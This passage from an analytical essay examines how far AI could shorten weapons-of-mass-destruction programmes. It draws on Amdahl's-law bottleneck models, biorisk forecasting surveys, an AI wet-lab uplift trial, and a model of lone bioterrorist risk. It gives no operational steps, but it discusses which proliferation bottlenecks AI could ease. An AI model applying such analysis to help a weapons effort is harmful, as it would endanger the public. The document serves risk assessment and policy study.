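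The 25-fold figure is far from ordinary practice. In one protein-engineering project that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe, automation cut the time from 6–12 months to six months, and shipping delays were part of the reason it didn't fall further. The project's researchers thought better planning could cut it to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two. Hebenstreit and colleagues also consulted eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments. All eight considered getting scientists to adopt new tools a critical bottleneck. A badly run weapons programme might waste whatever time AI saved it, just as many of the projects in Hymans's study made poor use of their scientists.

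Money can shorten the remaining work too. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research team that spends a third of its fixed budget on tasks done by machines. If those machines became infinitely productive, research would be 1.5 times as fast under Amdahl's law. Jones gets 2.25 times, because the team can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks, which speeds them up by another factor of 1.5.

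A weapons programme would get this second gain only where spending more speeds up the work. It could hire more welders, for example, but extra money helps less when a supplier refuses to sell.

### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

Jones's main finding is that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In the same example, AI that was infinitely productive at a quarter of the tasks people now do would speed up research by a factor of four at most. If it were infinitely productive at 90% of them, the limit would be a factor of 225.

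These figures depend on how much a slow task holds up the others. Jones relies on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the typical field behaved much as Amdahl's law predicts. That study compared teams of different people, not teams with different machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI.

Historical evidence supports the same point. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the existing kinds of machine kept improving at their actual pace, about 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The paper is preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated, a step they call heroic. Still, the result fits everyday experience with computers, which do arithmetic billions of times faster than people but have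 not made offices billions of times more productive.

Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes weak links. But s can rise. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. An estimate of 0.4 for s could be right for a weapons programme today but far too low for one that starts in 2035, if robots can do bench work by then.

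Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may slow AI's benefits but speed up its risks, since breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. His example is a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Building a weapon is different because the proliferator needs every link to hold, so weak links slow a weapons programme just as they slow a drug company.

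### Ideas waiting for a test

Mathematics is an example of a field where s is close to 1, because a computer can do both the thinking and much of the checking. According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts of results in October 2026. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Sciences that need experiments look different. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall adds that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

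Seven hours is a useful but modest saving. A scientist who now does 40 hours' work in 33 is about 1.2 times as fast. Hall reports that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output, which reduces the gain.

The survey supports the view that bottlenecks move to testing, but the evidence has limits. The respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A growing backlog doesn't mean that testing has slowed, and a longer list of hypotheses may let scientists choose better experiments. The scientists were also doing original research, whereas a proliferator copying a mature technology needs few new hypotheses. Its backlog would be possible reasons why a process keeps failing. AI could list these in minutes, but somebody would still have to try the remedies.

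Scientists also use AI largely for tasks that were never the slowest part of most experimental projects. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered the study's survey expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field.

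The microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues in London spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria pass on antibiotic resistance. Before the team had published its answer, Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that the agent returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the team's own first. Having that idea at the start would have saved the team years, but not the whole decade, because they would still have needed experiments to test it.

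Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, proposes a formula that predicts larger gains from AI than Amdahl's law does. It multiplies a team's productivity at four stages: choosing questions, having ideas, designing solutions and testing them. Taken literally, ten times as many good ideas would mean ten times as much innovation, even if testing did not improve. The growing backlogs suggest that real laboratories follow Amdahl's law more closely, and Oettl also notes that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole process.

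### Why s differs between weapons

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of s for any weapon of mass destruction, but the physical limits suggest where it is low.

Producing fissile material takes most of the time needed to build a nuclear weapon. A programme has to build a large plant, equip it and run it for long enough, and AI can speed up the planning much more than the construction or the running. The purchases and the plant are also visible. Allison and Herzog note that producing fissile material requires large facilities or releases detectable traces, which is why monitoring has long concentrated on it. Better engineering advice does not make suppliers less suspicious or other governments less watchful. Allison and Herzog cap proliferators' abilities in their model because of limits like these.

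Pakistan's programme took 18 years by Hymans's count, and its eventual centrifuge took six years to design by Kemp's estimate. Designing it instantly would have cut the programme to 12 years if no other work had been under way during those six. But the design work included building and testing machines, and other work went on alongside it, so faster thinking about the design would have saved less than six years. Good advice might also have saved time later, when the plant was running badly. This is only one project, but it fits a value of s nearer 0.4 than 0.8.

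Biological work probably has a higher s, because less of the delay comes from construction and restricted purchases and more from working out why a process fails, which is partly a matter of thinking. But Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help less in the later, weapons-specific stages, which have few civilian uses and so offer little data for AI to learn from. Good advice also doesn't make cells grow faster.

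AI may still save little time. In the Active Site trial, beginners who learned to grow cells tended to do so about six days sooner with AI.

For chemical weapons, s is harder to estimate. They don't require anything like a plant for producing fissile material, which should make s higher than for nuclear weapons. But there is little research left to speed up, and AI can do little to shorten the time it takes to obtain large quantities of chemicals and handle them safely. AI might therefore save less time here than in biology.

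### Small gains at many steps

People who expect acceleration have a stronger case when the calculation is about a project's chance of success instead of how long it takes. Suppose a project has eight independent steps, all of which must succeed, and a group has a 70% chance at each. Its chance of completing the project is 0.7⁸, or 5.8%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 80%, the overall chance rises to 16.8%.

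So a modest improvement at every step almost triples the chance of success. By a standard calculation, a trial with as many participants as Active Site's would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% on a single step.

However, this gain depends on AI helping with all eight steps. If it helped with only four, the overall chance would rise to 9.8%. If it made one step certain to succeed but didn't help with the others, the chance would rise only to 8.2%.

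The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which is rarely true, because a careful, well-run team tends to do well at all of them. In the extreme case, one underlying cause decides all eight steps, so a group either completes every step or fails every step. Its overall chance of success would then be 70% without AI and 80% with it, a much smaller relative gain than if the steps were independent. The Active Site results suggest that real projects lie between these extremes, since more than twice as many people completed both of the hardest core tasks as would be expected if the two were independent.

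AI can itself cause failures to occur together. DeBardeleben warns that agreement among several models does not show that an idea is sound if the models share training data and tend to fail in the same ways. A team that designs a pump with one model and checks it with a similar one may get the same mistake from both, and discover it only when the pump breaks.

Most important, a failed step doesn't have to end a project. If the group can try each step up to three times, with the same chance each time, its overall chance of success is about 80% without AI and 94% with it. A state that can keep trying until every step works will succeed either way, after an average of 11.4 attempts without AI and ten with it. AI would therefore save a persistent state about one attempt in eight, while the same help would nearly triple the chances of a small group with one attempt at each step.

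## The numerical forecasts and how they have fared

Most numerical forecasts of AI's effect on weapons of mass destruction concern biological weapons. They estimate the probability of an epidemic in a particular year, not the length of the access lag. Checking a very low yearly probability could take centuries. But forecasters have also predicted how good AI would become and how much it would help beginners in a laboratory, and some of those predictions can already be checked.

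### The 2025 expert survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both laboratory biology and biosecurity.

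Respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability by early 2026, and for some of these with safeguards in place. The median expert's answers included these:

| Scenario | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% | 3% |
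| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The ten-year figures are calculated from annual ones, assuming the same risk every year. At 0.3% a year, for example, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

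The survey used no model to link AI's abilities to the risk of an epidemic, so respondents had to judge for themselves how many people want to cause one, how many of them lack only the skill, and how often an attempt would succeed. Two experts could therefore both answer 1.5% for quite different reasons.

The median expert gave a slightly higher risk if AI did well on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test, than if AI actually enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus. This is odd, since a good test score is worrying mainly because it might lead to that kind of practical help. The difference may be noise, or respondents may have assumed that AI with a virologist's knowledge would help trained people, not only beginners.

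The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may also partly reflect respondents' expectations about AI progress beyond that one ability. If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, it would probably be progressing quickly in other ways too.

The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario. They include protection against attempts to trick models into giving dangerous help, a law requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders, and a requirement that frontier models be proprietary. The 0.4% estimate is therefore optimistic if the best open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier.

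### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, set out the intermediate steps explicitly. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that an individual or very small group will start an epidemic on purpose. The model has six parameters:

- how many people there are with a given level of education
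- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- how the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the authorities, reduce that number
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people would then die

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and others. He then compares today's risk with the risk in a future where AI has passed two tests. In the first, a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, a panel of experts judges AI's help with planning an attack satisfactory.

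In that future, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Over ten years, the chance rises from about 1.5% to just under 10%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have less training and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try. He does assume that AI makes people in these groups twice as likely to try as they are now.

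The weakest estimate in the model is how often a capable person attempts an attack. Righetti assumes that about one attack in five would become an epidemic, so a 0.15% yearly risk of an epidemic implies a 0.75% yearly chance that someone capable attacks. Spread over 89,000 people, that is roughly one in 12 million per person per year. Nobody can measure a rate that low for something that has almost never happened, so Righetti drew on past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with rare events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

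The rate could be even lower. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically preferred technologies that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. If the true rate of attempts were a tenth of Righetti's estimate both with and without AI, both risks would also fall to a tenth, but AI would still multiply the risk by seven. The model is therefore more informative about the factor by which AI multiplies the risk than about how large the risk is.

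Righetti gives wide 90% ranges, 0.02% to 1.4% a year for today's risk and 0.15% to 13% for the future with AI, and the two overlap a lot. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and made their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers filled in the same model after seeing his reasoning.

The institute's 1.5% risk estimate assumes that AI scores well on a written test, while Righetti's 1.0% assumes that AI improves people's results in laboratory work. AI soon passed the written test but did not clearly help beginners in the laboratory.

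### Which forecasts can be scored

Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs is a poor way to find out which estimate is right. The chance of a decade without one is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so such a decade would only slightly favor the lower estimate.

Even a bold forecast can be hard to judge on a single outcome. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Neither an attack nor five years without one could prove that estimate wrong. Judging whether the experts tended to exaggerate would require a long series of such forecasts.

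Forecasts of what AI can do are much easier to score, and respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated its progress. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought AI would match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio to compare AI with five teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also achieved a second capability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

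The people surveyed included superforecasters and specialists in biosecurity, so neither general forecasting skill nor knowledge of the subject prevented the mistake.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

A different forecasting exercise tested the next step, from what AI knows to what beginners can do with it. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks. The median answers were well above the actual results:

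| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The forecast for the internet group was not badly wrong. If the true success rate had been 12%, there would have been about a 9% chance that five or fewer of the 76 people finished. But if the true rate with AI had been 27%, a result as low as four of 77 would have been almost impossible. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would have been less than 1%.

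Far fewer novices succeeded with AI in the trial than the forecasters expected, but the forecasters may have been closer on how much AI multiplies the chance of success. Their medians imply that AI would make success a little over twice as likely, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

The superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least. Ten of the 15 people who did best across 12 questions about the trial were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant, although the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of the samples they simulated from the data.

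The virologists expected a smaller relative benefit from AI than the superforecasters did, with success rising by a third instead of doubling. Their main error was thinking the tasks would be easy for beginners, with or without AI. Experienced people may underestimate how hard a task is because they no longer notice the skills they use, much as some of Collins's laser builders left out details they did not know were important.

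Specialists have also been more worried than superforecasters about biological catastrophe in general. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares the two groups' answers in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median forecast for a catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen was 3% among biorisk experts and 0.8% among superforecasters. For human extinction from the same cause, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. The trial is one of the few chances to check the two groups against a real outcome on a related subject. It favours the superforecasters, though only on how beginners perform in a laboratory. But superforecasters expected AI to take until 2030 to reach abilities that it soon had.

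Forecasters therefore underestimated the models and overestimated what novices would do with them. These errors partly cancel out in an estimate of the overall risk, but they may not keep doing so. A better model, a better way of using it or a more skilled user could narrow the gap between the knowledge AI can provide and what people achieve with it.

### How views moved afterwards

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer before the trial's results came out was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier survey.

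That is surprising, because o3 had matched the top team of virologists before this second survey began, and the experts in the first survey had said that such a result would raise the risk to 1.5%. The respondents may have been different people, and some may not have known about o3's result. Or people may imagine an impressive AI system when they answer a hypothetical question, and be less impressed when a real system passes the test and little else seems to change. If so, the 1.5% may be less informative about the effect of that particular test than it appears.

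Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The 15 most accurate forecasters moved from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A modest change makes sense given how few people finished the trial. The failure of most novices also provides little evidence about states, trained scientists or laboratory accidents, all of which contribute to the risk of a human-caused outbreak.

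Forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first round, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Over ten years, those risks amount to about one chance in 2,000 and one in ten. The answers were closer together in the second round, but by then respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of the agreement may come from people moving towards the group.

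The forecasters also said how they would revise their estimates of the yearly outbreak risk if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median would rise to 0.7%. If half succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. That is very close to the 1.25% from the 2025 survey for AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, so the two surveys' results agree fairly well on questions about practical ability.

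Righetti's model is more sensitive to skill than the forecasters' answers are. In the forecasters' answers, a gain of 20 percentage points in the laboratory adds about 0.4 points to the yearly risk. In Righetti's model, a gain of ten points among graduates, combined with help in planning an attack, adds about 0.85 points. The tasks differ, and the planning help may explain some of the gap. But the comparison suggests that the forecasters, more than Righetti, think the risk is limited by other obstacles, such as a lack of people who want to start an epidemic.

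They do not expect a repeat to find much. Their median forecast is that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, which shows how closely the forecasters agreed. The result itself can't be predicted that precisely, because in a group of 77, one more person finishing would raise the success rate by 1.3 percentage points.

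The 7% may be too low. The forecasters had just seen their earlier predictions turn out much too high, so they may have overcorrected. They also answered without knowing how good the models of late 2026 would be. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the old mistakes, which also suggests the forecast may be too low, though novices would still have to grow cells and produce the virus. The forecast appears untested so far.

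### The earlier alarm about 3D printing

People have also made alarming predictions about 3D printing and nuclear weapons. Montgomery cites a 2015 article on a Washington Post blog about home-printed guns, whose headline ended "Next it Will be Nuclear Weapons. Really." In 2018 another article suggested that Iran could use 3D printing to get around sanctions. More careful writers argued that printing might lower the barriers to entry or speed up existing routes to a weapon.

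Montgomery finds no evidence that 3D printing has increased the risk of proliferation by states or private groups. In 2017 the German parliament's technology assessment office called ideas about what 3D printing could do "often highly exaggerated". It pointed to slow speeds, difficulty with large parts and the manual work needed before and after printing.

Printing also hides a weapons programme less well than the warnings implied. Governments already control some of the powders that a programme would need, so ordering them could reveal it. A plant of printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as a plant of ordinary ones. Montgomery thinks the states most likely to benefit from printing are those that already have advanced nuclear weapons.

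His finding of no evidence comes from a 2017 study, only two years after the headline, so it can't show that printing has had no effect since. Secret programmes are also hard to observe, and a state might use printing to get closer to a bomb without building one. Still, no new nuclear-armed state has appeared since 2015, and nobody has produced a convincing case in which printing was decisive.

Most people who raised the alarm about printing gave no dates or probabilities, so we can't say exactly how wrong they were. "Next" could mean two years or fifty. But they seem to have made the same mistake as the forecasters of the Active Site trial, who expected people to get more out of a new technology than people actually did.

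This is a reason for some scepticism about AI, but the comparison is limited because an AI model might explain why a part failed, which a printer does not do. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They argue that analysts cannot assign probabilities to AI disasters they have not imagined. Every survey described here has that weakness, because respondents can estimate only the risks they are asked about.

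### Predictions about the first major attack

In an October 2026 pre-mortem for the Belfer Center, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and his colleagues imagine that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack has happened and consider which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have contributed to it. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may occur.

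In a Harvard Gazette interview (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*), Casper defined a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is similar to the thresholds in some AI laws. He expected the attack to involve biological, chemical or cyber means, since these are the risks that AI companies and government institutes mainly test for. He also expected it to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

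The expectation about the means is easy to check after an attack. The expectation about the model is harder to check, because it would be wrong only if the attackers had used a closed model with good safeguards, and almost any safeguards that failed would look poor after a disaster. Grading each model's safeguards in advance would make for a better test.

The predictions also describe how an attack would happen, not how likely one is, so they can't be scored until an attack occurs. The closest recent survey on likelihood is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which asked its panel in May and June about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it occurred, was equally likely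 to come before or after the end of 2035.

These high figures are weak evidence about weapons of mass destruction, because the respondents most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They ranked deliberate weaponization of AI lower, alongside transport accidents. An AI error that caused a large industrial accident would count, even with no proliferator involved.

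### The gap for nuclear and chemical weapons

There appears to be no comparable published survey for nuclear or chemical weapons. Such a survey would ask experts for the probability of a new weapons programme or a major attack with and without particular AI abilities. The 2022 tournament asked about nuclear catastrophe in general, which depends mostly on states that already have the weapons. Bajema and Zarka asked specialists about all three kinds of weapon, but published no numerical ratings. Allison and Herzog's index gives numbers for nuclear weapons, but they come from assumed growth rates, not a survey.

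Respondents to a nuclear survey might disagree very widely. Righetti points out that the researchers Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions. Secret state programmes are also rare and may stay hidden for years, so forecasters would get little feedback on whether they were right.

The surveys on biology suggest getting around this by asking about steps that researchers can test within a year or two. Forecasters could predict how much sooner AI would help a team of engineers new to a civilian field get a demanding machine working, or how many chemistry students would complete a difficult but harmless synthesis. They could also say how each possible result would change their estimate of the access lag in years. Researchers could check the predictions by running the trials, and the changes in the estimates would show how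 much the forecasters think engineering or laboratory skill matters compared with materials, money and the risk of discovery.
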